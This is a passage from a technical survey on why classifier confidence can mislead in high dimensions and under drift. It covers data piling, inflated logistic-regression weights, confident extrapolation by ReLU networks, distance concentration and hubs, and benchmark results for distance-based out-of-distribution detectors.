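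The square root of $d$ appears because $r$ stays fixed while $d$ grows. If every feature instead moves up or down at random by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, then $r=\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and the margin changes by about $\varepsilon$ at any $d$. Extra features then make the distance more sensitive without making the margin less sensitive.

A stable margin is often desirable, because a change that is irrelevant to the label should not affect the confidence. It becomes a problem when the change is relevant but the classifier has not learned this. If a new malware family relies on system functions that the classifier gives almost no weight, the classifier can label the family's apps "benign" with the same confidence as before.

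The argument fails when the direction of drift is not random. A shift of length 10 at an angle of 60° to $w$ moves the margin by 5, however many features there are. Drift can align with $w$ in several ways. Malware authors may deliberately change the features that detectors rely on. A single cause, such as brighter lighting, can raise all the features together. If the weights are equal and positive, an increase of 0.1 in each of 10,000 features moves the margin by 10. The data may also vary in only a few directions. If both $w$ and the drift lie within a 25-dimensional subspace, a random shift of length 10 inside it moves the margin by about 2.

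The contrast between random and directed changes also applies to neural networks, although they are not linear. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the confidence of image classifiers on noise images. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 46%. They searched for the changes that raised confidence most, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average confidence rose to 100%, although the images still looked like noise. This is a worst case, because ordinary drift involves no such search, but it rules out any general claim that confidence is insensitive to change in high dimensions.

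### Data piling

Suppose we want a linear classifier that gives every training point of one class the score $+1$ and every point of the other class $-1$. This requires

$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

where $y_i$ is the label, written as $+1$ or $-1$. There are $n$ equations and $d+1$ unknowns. If $d\ge n-1$ and the points are in general position, a solution exists for any labels at all, including wrong ones. All training points of a class then have exactly the same margin. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) calls this complete data piling and gives the same threshold.

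Marron and Todd (2002), in *Distance Weighted Discrimination*, illustrated the effect with 20 points per class and 39 features. The features were standard normal, except that the class means in the first feature were $+2.2$ and $-2.2$. The best possible classifier uses only that feature and has an error rate of about 1.4%. A variant of Fisher's linear discriminant found a direction along which the training points formed two piles, but this direction was almost perpendicular to the best one. When they varied the number of features $d$, piling began as $d$ approached 39 and was perfect beyond it, where the two piles slowly moved apart as $d$ increased.

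The piles can be far apart even if the features contain no information about the labels. Take 40 training points with 10,000 standard normal features and labels decided by coin toss. Each point is about 100 from the origin, and the directions from the origin to any two points are nearly perpendicular. The vector $w$ can therefore point partly towards every positive example and partly away from every negative one. This puts every training point on the correct side with a margin of about $\sqrt{d/n}=15.8$. New points have margins that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and half of their predicted labels are wrong.

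In such a case, the training margins give no information about how reliable the classifier is. A confidence threshold based on them will be far too high, and an alarm that compares new margins with them will flag ordinary new data as drift. Using held-out data avoids both errors, because the classifier has not adapted to those data.

The support vector machine is less vulnerable, since it chooses the boundary that maximises the smallest margin. In the 39-feature example its direction was much closer to the best one, but many training points still piled up at the minimum distance from the boundary. Marron and Todd proposed distance weighted discrimination, which instead minimises the sum of the reciprocals of all the distances from the boundary, so every point influences the direction. In the example, this method produced no piling and came even closer to the best direction.

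Independent test data can pile up too. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) recounts that when $d$ grows while $n$ stays fixed, the setting Hall, Marron and Neeman studied in 2005, there can be a second kind of piling direction along which this happens, and a classifier that uses it approaches perfect accuracy. For example, if the class means differ by a small fixed amount in every feature, the gap between them grows as $\sqrt d$, while the spread of new points along the line joining the means stays the same. The spread therefore becomes negligible relative to the gap. Piling of new data is a sign of strong signal, unlike piling of training data, which is not evidence about the classes.

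Whether piling is a practical concern depends on the number of examples $n$ as well as the number of features $d$. In the Android app data of Herzog and colleagues, one month of training data has more features than examples. A year of data has at least twice as many examples as features, so complete piling is no longer possible in general.

### Inflated scores in logistic regression

A milder form of the problem remains below the piling threshold. Logistic regression assumes that the probability of the positive class is $\sigma(w_\star\cdot x)$, where $w_\star$ contains the true weights and $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the logistic function. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the $\hat w$ that makes the observed training labels most probable.

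Classical theory keeps $d$ fixed and lets $n$ grow, and in that limit the estimated weights are unbiased. Textbooks often treat five or ten examples per feature as enough. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, instead let $d$ and $n$ grow together in a fixed ratio and found that the estimated weights scatter around $\alpha_\star$ times the true weights, with $\alpha_\star$ greater than 1. Both $\alpha_\star$ and the amount of scatter depend only on the ratio $d/n$ and on the signal strength, which is the standard deviation of the true score $w_\star\cdot x$.

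The paper's main numerical case has 4,000 examples, 800 features and a true score with variance 5. The theory gives $\alpha_\star=1.499$, so with five examples per feature, the weights are about 50% too large. With ten examples per feature, they are still 17% too large.

The inflation arises because the fit adapts to chance patterns in the training data, which puts the training points farther on the correct side of the boundary than new points would be. Larger weights raise the predicted probability of these points' labels, so fitting produces weights whose scale suits the training margins but is too large for new data.

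Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give a formula for what this does to confidence. Among new inputs with stated probability $p$ for the positive class, the true frequency of that class is

$$\operatorname{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p)+\|w_\star\|\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and the true weights, $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the score that corresponds to $p$. The formula assumes independent standard normal features. Its first term shrinks the stated score to correct for inflated weights and a wrong direction. The second represents the part of the true score that the classifier misses. Averaging over it pulls confident predictions further towards 50%, because the logistic curve flattens at high scores.

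Putting the constants of Sur and Candès into this formula gives the following accuracies:

| Examples per feature | Inflation $\alpha_\star$ | Accuracy at 90% stated confidence | Accuracy at 99% stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 70% | 85% |
| 10 | 1.17 | 81% | 96% |

In the first row, 15% of the predictions with a stated confidence of 99% are wrong, even though nothing has drifted, the model has the correct form, and there are five times as many examples as features.

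Bai and colleagues proved that when $d/n$ is small, logistic regression is overconfident at every stated probability above one half, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$. In classical theory, where $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally likely at any given probability. Simulations by Bai and colleagues with only 100 features closely matched their formula, even at four examples per feature.

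The proofs assume normally distributed features, labels that follow the logistic model exactly and no regularisation. The first assumption seems to matter least. Sur and Candès repeated their main case with simulated genetic data, in which each feature takes only three values, and found the same inflation. Bai and colleagues found clear overconfidence in a logistic classifier fitted to 25,000 photographs, with 3,072 features each, from five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The overconfidence was worse when they replaced the true labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model, which made the model's form correct, so the effect can occur without a badly chosen model.

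However, overconfidence is not guaranteed for every kind of classifier. Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the logistic function that makes the classifier underconfident, but only for stated probabilities between about 0.50 and 0.51. The logistic function flattens everywhere above zero, which is enough to guarantee overconfidence, whereas their replacement gets steeper at first.

If there are too few examples per feature, some hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly and the maximum-likelihood fit does not exist. Larger weights then always increase the likelihood, so the weights grow without limit and almost every confidence approaches 100%. If the labels are pure noise, this happens once there are fewer than two examples per feature. A finite fit requires more examples when the signal is stronger.

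The formula also describes one form of real drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the true weights rotate. If $\cos\theta$ falls from 0.85, its value with five examples per feature, to 0.6, the confidences stay the same, but accuracy at a stated confidence of 90% falls from 70% to 62%. This additional loss does not depend on the number of features, since a rotation through the same angle would cause a similar loss in two dimensions.

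### Regularisation and recalibration

Few people use logistic regression without regularisation, usually a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ added to the training loss. The penalty shrinks the weights, which counteracts their inflation. Bai and colleagues expect it to improve calibration in general, provided it does not turn the weights too far from the true direction.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated the effect exactly for a closely related model, in which the true score plus normal noise determines the label. As $\lambda$ increases, overconfidence shrinks and eventually turns into underconfidence. Of the usual ways to choose $\lambda$, minimising the logistic loss on validation data generally gave much less overconfidence than minimising the number of errors, with almost the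 same accuracy. With many examples per feature and noisy labels, minimising the number of errors gave less overconfidence.

Accuracy is a poor guide to overconfidence. With ten examples per feature and moderate noise, the unregularised classifier was overconfident and had an error rate of 17.4%. The best possible method for the same training data, which averages over all plausible weights, was perfectly calibrated and had an error rate of 17.3%.

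Clarté and colleagues also compared the two methods input by input. The value of $\lambda$ that gave better average calibration could make the stated confidence vary more from the ideal confidence on individual inputs.

The other remedy is to correct the scores after training. In *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, Li and Sur (2025) show that if the scale of the features and the true score is known, the correction depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true weights. Their method, angular calibration, rescales the score by $\cos\theta$ and averages over random noise of size $\sin\theta$. If the estimated weights are perpendicular to the true ones, every input gets the same probability. They prove that the result is calibrated when $d$ and $n$ grow together, and that no other function of the score comes closer to the true probabilities.

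The same paper gives the first high-dimensional guarantee for Platt scaling, a much older method that fits $\sigma(As+B)$ to held-out labels, where $s$ is the classifier's score. When the true link between score and probability is a normal cumulative distribution function, which the logistic function closely resembles, Platt scaling converges to the angular method as the held-out set grows.

Li and Sur tested angular calibration and Platt scaling on 512 features from an image network, with 300 training examples. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.124 before correction and 0.020 after angular calibration. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.056 with 100 held-out labels and 0.026 with 500. But the labels were simulated, and angular calibration used the true angle because the method for estimating it was unstable on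 real features. For now, Platt scaling with a few hundred labels is the more practical choice.

Both methods are strictly increasing corrections, so they cannot fix a ranking that is poor because $\hat w$ points in the wrong direction. Their guarantees also require new inputs and labels to follow the same distribution as the training data. If the true weights rotate, a correction based on the old angle is too weak.

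### Why ReLU networks extrapolate confidently

The remaining mechanism applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), even with few features and many examples. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. A network of ReLUs therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

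Hein and colleagues multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so the point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Within that region, the gap between any two class scores is $\alpha s+c$, where $s$ and $c$ are constants. Unless the two highest scores rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

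Suppose a two-class network gives an input a score gap of 4, which corresponds to a confidence of 98.2%. If the constant $c$ is zero, doubling the input doubles the gap to 8 and raises the confidence to 99.97%. Tripling the input raises the confidence to 99.9994%, even though scaling the input adds no evidence for the label.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Temperature scaling does not help, since dividing the scores by 2 reduces the gap from 8 to 4, but doubling the input a second time brings it back to 8.

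The result depends on the linear pieces, so it does not hold for every neural network. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose class scores are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$, one for each training point $x_i$. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and the confidence approaches $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

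### How far drifted data lie from the training data

The theorem describes a limit at infinite distance, and drifted data seldom lie that far away, but networks also become highly confident at modest distances. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, about 8 to 10 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 28 for one trained on photographed house numbers.

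Scaled images usually contain pixel values outside the valid range. When Hein and colleagues replaced these with the nearest valid values, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. This answers part of the objection, but the images remain artificial. Confidence was lower on real photographs of unfamiliar things. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100. The last two figures are still too high for objects that belong to none of the network's classes, but they are well below the confidence approaching 100% that the theorem describes.

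The theorem is most relevant when drift multiplies the features. If a sensor's gain doubles, all its readings double, which is the change the proof covers. Features that take only the values 0 and 1, like those of the Android detectors, cannot be scaled this way. High dimension also offers some protection against drift in a random direction. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features and a weight vector of length 1, a random shift must have a length of about 400 to raise a score from 4 to 8, whereas standard normal inputs typically lie about 100 from their centre.

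The theorem does not apply to some network designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation rescales the activations separately for each input, so the class scores stay bounded however large the input is. Batch normalisation does not bound the scores, because it uses scaling constants fixed during training. Layer normalisation keeps confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%, but bounded scores can still be high enough for a confidence of 99.9%.

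### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

In work first released in 2023, Rashid and colleagues add a class for inputs that belong to none of the others. An ordinary class's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the network's last layer, while the extra class's score is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights. As the activations grow, the extra class's score eventually exceeds those of all the ordinary classes.

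A network with one activation $G$ shows the effect. Let class A have the score $2G$, class B the score 0 and the extra class the score $G^2/4-5$:

| Activation $G$ | Score of A | Score of extra class | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 99.95% |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 12 | 24 | 31 | 0.1% |

Confidence in A still rises at first, then drops sharply once the extra class's score catches up with A's. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network, the extra class becomes the most probable far enough along almost every line from the origin. The proof does not give the distance at which this happens, which depends on training. They trained with 300,000 miscellaneous images as examples of the extra class.

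They tested the method on random inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000. Standard networks accepted 99% to 100% of these at the usual threshold, measured by FPR95, and networks with the new class accepted none. Networks with an ordinary extra class, which used a linear score and the same training images, accepted anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the data set and the type of scaling.

The squares made little difference on realistic unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six test sets was 51% for the standard network, 6.0% with the squared score and 5.7% with the ordinary extra class. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of unfamiliar images. The theorem solves the problem of very distant inputs, which matters for features without natural limits, but it helps little with images closer to the training data.

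Rashid and colleagues also measured calibration on rotated digits and on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both of which resemble input drift. A version of their method that fine-tunes an already trained network was the best calibrated at rotations beyond 30°. On the corrupted images, it was less well calibrated than outlier exposure, an older method that has no extra class and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when given an unfamiliar image.

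## Measurements of distances in real data and learned features

Researchers have measured the contrast between distances in images, gene activity, text and the internal features of neural networks. The contrast varies widely, and the number of features does not predict it well.

### Contrast in images, text and gene data

Beyer and colleagues concluded from their simulations that nearest neighbours can lose their meaning with as few as 10 to 15 features. At $d=10$, the farthest point was only about ten times as far away as the nearest.

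Distances were less concentrated in their real data than in their simulations. They described each of about 13,500 images by a colour histogram, which records how much of each colour the image contains, and used principal component analysis to reduce it from 256 numbers to 64. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. With 64 independent uniform features, this would be true of every query, because the median point is only about 1.4 times as far away as the nearest. The images therefore had much more contrast than the simulations would suggest for 64 features, though still less than data in two or three dimensions.

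Durrant and Kabán compared distances in four text collections and three gene-expression datasets, which record how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample. The dataset with the most concentrated distances had 25 samples and 9,857 features. For every sample in it, the median distance to the others was at most 1.29 times the distance to the nearest. The ratio was at most 1.53 for a set of brain tumours. Distances in the text collections were much more spread out, even though these collections had between 4,563 and 13,649 features.

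The more concentrated gene data were also harder to classify. A nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 29.7% on the brain tumours and 3.8% on a leukaemia set with slightly more contrast. Durrant and Kabán suggest that concentration is a major source of the difficulty, but three data sets are little evidence for this. The brain tumour set has only 42 samples across five classes, which would make it hard to classify at any contrast. Small samples also lower the contrast, since the nearest of 24 other points is seldom as close as the nearest of the 1,739 available in the largest text collection.

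He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, used four larger samples, each with 95,000 image descriptors (lists of numbers that summarise an image or part of one). They divided the average distance from a query by the distance to its nearest neighbour. They call this ratio relative contrast too, but it uses the average distance instead of the farthest, and it equals 1 when there is no contrast. The last column of the table gives the approximate ratio for the same number of points with independent uniform features.

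| Descriptor | Features | Directions holding 85% of the variance | Average / nearest distance | Ratio for independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (local image patches) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 | 1.27 |
| GIST (overall layout) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 | 1.07 |
| Counts of typical patches | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.02 |

All four sets have more contrast than they would if their features were independent. The ratio falls as the number of directions holding most of the variance rises, but the number of features is a poor predictor of it. The colour histograms have more than ten times as many features as SIFT and slightly more contrast. Only about 3% of their entries are nonzero, and in simulations He and colleagues always found more contrast in sparser data. These ratios are for Euclidean distance. With Manhattan distance, SIFT had the most contrast,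 but GIST and the patch counts still had much less than SIFT and the colour histograms.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

Real data sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of low contrast on a ranking by distance. In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010), Houle, Kriegel and colleagues built artificial data sets in which they could vary one property at a time. Most had 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with the number of features rising from 10 to 640. A relevant feature had its own mean and spread in each cluster, while an irrelevant feature was uniform noise. Every feature was relevant in one series, but in another only the first 10 were, so every added feature was noise.

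For each point, they ranked all the others by distance and computed the AUROC, which here is the chance that a member of the same cluster ranks ahead of a non-member. In both series, relative contrast fell as the number of features $d$ grew. The clusters still became easier to separate as $d$ grew when all the features were relevant. When only 10 of 640 were relevant, the average AUROC stayed below 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from a random ranking.

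Contrast fell in both series of simulations, but only the irrelevant features harmed the ranking, as the dilution calculation for distance scores predicts. The literature often treats loss of contrast and loss of ranking as one problem, but these results separate them, so low contrast does not prove that a distance-based confidence score fails.

Houle and colleagues also replaced the distance between two points with a measure of how many near neighbours they share. This improved the rankings considerably, provided the original distances separated the clusters to some degree. In three real image collections, two of handwritten digits and one of photographed objects, distances within a class overlapped little with distances between classes.

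Low contrast makes fixed thresholds fragile, and Houle and colleagues warn against relying on absolute distances. Suppose a distance score accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and drift then increases all distances by 3% without affecting the labels. If the distances are normally distributed with a relative spread of 20%, the share of familiar inputs rejected rises from 5% to about 7%. If the spread is 1%, it rises to about 91%. The drift preserves the ranking of the inputs in both cases, so new unlabelled data would be enough to reset the threshold.

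### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Data with many features can vary in only a few independent directions, and the number of these is the intrinsic dimension. The TwoNN method estimates it from each point's two nearest neighbours. If the data fill $m$ directions evenly around a point, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. Let $\mu$ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. The first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that it lies at least $t$ times closer is $t^{-m}$. With $n$ points, this gives the estimate

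$$\hat m=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mu_i}$$

as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) states it. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut, which divides $\log 2$ by the logarithm of the median ratio. A median ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, 1.07 means about 10, and 1.007 about 100. The estimate is therefore a measure of contrast among the closest neighbours, expressed as a number of dimensions.

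Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, applied a related estimator, which uses more than two neighbours, to 50 real data sets. Some of their results were:

| Data | Features | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, as pixels | 64 | 9.6 |
| Handwritten digits, as computed features | 216 | 8.5 |
| Ovarian cancer samples | 15,154 | 9.6 |
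| Lung cancer samples | 12,533 | 60 |
| Newsgroup messages | 7,827 | 3,226 |

The last figure is not a credible count of directions, since there were only 1,999 messages, but it does mean that each message's closest neighbours were almost equally far from it. This is compatible with the well-spread distances that Durrant and Kabán found in text collections, because they compared the nearest document with the median one and used a different distance. Distances can vary widely across a data set even when the closest points, which a nearest-neighbour score uses, are almost equally far away.

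Estimates of intrinsic dimension for neural networks are also far below the number of features. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates for the token embeddings of the Pythia language models, which contain one vector per word fragment. The estimates rise from 25 in a model with 410 million parameters, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, to 122 in one with 12 billion parameters, whose vectors have 5,120. According to the paper, a group of unusually short vectors inflates such estimates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of the six language models it examined, so a distance score can behave differently depending on which layer supplies its features.

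Intrinsic dimension also determines how much additional data reduces nearest-neighbour distances. Gao, Hou and Lin (2026), in *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, prove that the distance to the $k$-th neighbour among $n$ points scales as $(k/n)^{1/s}$, where $s$ is the intrinsic dimension near the query. Halving this distance takes about a thousand times as much data if $s=10$, and about $10^{30}$ times as much if $s=100$. *OCCAM* (2024) found that nearest-neighbour distances in the features of three image networks shrank quickly as the sample grew, which suggests a low intrinsic dimension.

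Gao and colleagues' theorem allows successive observations to depend on one another, as they do in a data stream, if the dependence fades fast enough. It does not allow drift, because every observation must follow the same distribution. Their experiments give some idea of what happens when that condition fails. On real time series, nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 74.8% accuracy whether they used the full data or at most 64 principal components. In short-term forecasting, the average percentage error was 16% when the neighbours came from the same group of series and 27% when they came from another source.

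### Hubs

A hub is a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. If we list each point's five nearest neighbours, the average point appears in five lists, but some points can appear in far more than others. Radovanović and colleagues counted these appearances for 10,000 random points with independent uniform features. At $d=3$, no point appeared in more than about a dozen lists, but at $d=100$, some appeared in more than a hundred. These were mostly points close to the centre of the data.

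A point near the centre is slightly closer than average to all the others. In high dimensions this small difference matters because the other differences between distances are small too. For 10,000 points with many independent normal features, a point whose squared distance from the centre is typical appears in about 0.3 nearest-neighbour lists on average. One whose squared distance is two standard deviations below the mean appears in about 45. These figures barely change as $d$ grows further, so hubs persist even as relative contrast vanishes.

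In the 50 real data sets, the unevenness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues then shuffled each feature's values among the points, which raises the intrinsic dimension by destroying the dependence between features but keeps the number of features the same. The counts became considerably more uneven in most of the data sets.

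If a confidence score is based on how many of an input's neighbours share a label, a hub whose label does not match those around it can distort the score of every input that has it as a neighbour. The errors therefore come in groups. Radovanović and colleagues found that the total share of neighbours with the wrong label was almost uncorrelated with intrinsic dimension and depended mainly on how much the classes overlapped within clusters. High intrinsic dimension did, however, concentrate the wrong neighbours in fewer points. When the researchers reduced the votes of these points, a nearest-neighbour classifier became more accurate on the four data sets they show.

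Scores based on the distance itself have a different problem. Points that appear in few lists tend to be far from their own neighbours, so the score can flag them as unfamiliar even though they come from the training distribution. The reverse error occurs for inputs near the centre. Suppose there are 10,000 training points with 1,000 independent standard normal features. A new input from the same distribution is typically about 41 from its nearest neighbour. If half of its features are missing and the system fills them in with their averages, the distance falls to about 36, so the damaged input is scored as more familiar than an intact one.

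### Embeddings from language and vision models

Modern systems often compute distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image. In *Exploring the Meaningfulness of Nearest Neighbor Search in High-Dimensional Space*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the ratio used by He and colleagues for real embeddings of six text collections and two image collections. As the dimension grew, the ratio quickly approached 1 for random vectors, but for text embeddings it fluctuated and stayed clearly above 1. Changing the distance function changed the values but mostly kept the data sets in the same order.

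Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion but tested only synthetic vectors. He drew 500 points at a time from standard probability distributions with independent features, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, relative contrast collapsed, hubs emerged, and small perturbations increasingly changed which point was nearest. He warns that such instability could cause language models to receive irrelevant documents. The experiments confirm what the theorems predict for independent features, but they do not show that search among real embeddings is unstable, because those have dependent features and a much lower intrinsic dimension. Independent random points also contain no groups of related items, so a change of nearest neighbour loses no information about meaning.

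In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) used synthetic vectors and real embeddings to study systems that represent each document by a set of vectors. Some systems compare a query with a document by finding the closest document vector for each query vector and adding up these distances. They proved that this method preserves contrast if the individual vectors have enough of it and the sets meet some further conditions, which held comfortably for the real embeddings they checked. Averaging the distances over all pairs of vectors can destroy the contrast, because the many unrelated pairs outweigh a few close matches. A distance score that averages over a varied training set may lose contrast for the same reason.

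Hubs occur in real embeddings. *GICDM* (2026) counted how often images appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other images, using the features of several vision networks. Even in the least affected case, DINOv2 (1,024 features) on ImageNet, the most frequent 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. According to the paper, without hubs the most frequent 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would never appear. *NeighborRetr* (2025) found a similar imbalance in text-to-image search, where many images were rarely or never among the 15 nearest to a query.

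Such hubs can be harmful in one comparison and useful in another. A language model predicts the next word fragment by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for each fragment. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that the hubs in this comparison are fragments that are common in the given kind of context. A common fragment should be a likely prediction in many places, so removing these hubs would discard useful information.

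## Benchmark tests of distance scores on unfamiliar images

Most of the evidence on distance scores in neural networks comes from tests in which researchers train a classifier on one image collection, mix test images from that collection with images from others, and measure how well a score separates the two groups. The training collection is usually CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1k, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The added images show none of the training classes, so every label the classifier gives them is wrong. AUROC is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher confidence score than an unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so a random score would have an FPR95 of 95%.

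### Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score in 2018. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the version now in use, which takes the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes just before its class scores. Let $\mu_c$ be the average of these features over the training images of class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance within classes, pooled over all classes. The score is

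$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

and a high value marks an image as unfamiliar. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the ordinary variance in that direction. A deviation of 3 therefore adds only 0.09 to the score in a direction with standard deviation 10, but 900 in a direction with standard deviation 0.1.

This rescaling gives every direction the same variance, which raises $d_{\text{eff}}$ to $d$ and makes distances within a class concentrate more strongly. For normally distributed features, the squared distance to an image's own class centre has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, a relative spread of 4.4% at $d=1024$. The rescaling can make unfamiliar images easier to detect if they deviate in many directions, but harder if they deviate in only a few.

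Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version of $M(x)$ in 2021. It fits one more normal distribution to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to that distribution from $M(x)$. If the class means do not differ along some direction of the rescaled features, that direction adds the same amount to both distances and cancels. The relative score therefore removes noise from directions that do not separate the known classes, but it also cannot detect anything unusual along them.

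*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a nearest-neighbour score that assumes no particular distribution of the features. The method scales every feature vector to length 1, $z=\phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, and measures the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th nearest training vector. Since all the vectors have the same length, this distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

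### Subspace Nearest Neighbor

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, attribute the errors of distance scores to the large number of features. They cite Beyer and colleagues' theorem and Houle and colleagues' finding that irrelevant features make neighbour rankings less reliable. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, trains the network to base each class score on a small subset of its features.

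An ordinary network computes the score of class $c$ by multiplying each feature $h_i(x)$ by a weight $w_{c,i}$ and adding up the products. Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds up only the $s$ largest products:

$$f_c(x)=\max_{R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}R_i\,w_{c,i}\,h_i(x),\qquad R_i\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_i R_i=s$$

The mask $R$ marks which features count towards the class score. If the products are 4, 3, −1 and −2 and $s=2$, the score is 4 + 3 = 7, whereas an ordinary network would add all four products and get 4. The mask can differ for every class and every image. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on these scores, so each step adjusts only the weights of the selected features. In the main experiments, the network had 342 features and the mask kept a quarter of them.

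After training, the method scores a new image by its normalised nearest-neighbour distance, using all 342 features without a mask. The method therefore changes how the network learns its features, but not how many features the distance uses.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Network | FPR95, nearest neighbours | FPR95, Subspace Nearest Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | six other collections | DenseNet-101 | 47.2% | 31.3% |
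| CIFAR-100 | six other collections | ResNet-50 | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | six other collections | DenseNet-101 | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 58.3% | 50.1% |

The method did better in every row without losing classification accuracy. Much of the 16-point gain in the first row comes from a single collection of cropped scenes, where FPR95 fell from 66.6% to 24.4%. On photographs of places, it fell only from 93.9% to 88.2%.

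### Testing the dimensionality explanation

Ghosal and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour gives an estimate of how dense the training data are around a point, because a small ball that contains $k$ points implies a high density. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average true density between typical and atypical regions, and $\hat\Delta$ the same difference in estimated density. With $n$ training examples,

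$$\hat\Delta\;\ge\;\Delta-O\!\left(\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)$$

The error term grows with $d$, which weakens the guarantee but is not evidence that the score gets worse. Once the error term exceeds $\Delta$, the theorem only bounds $\hat\Delta$ below by a negative number, which is compatible with excellent detection. Detection also requires only that the distances be in the right order, which is possible even if the density estimates are poor.

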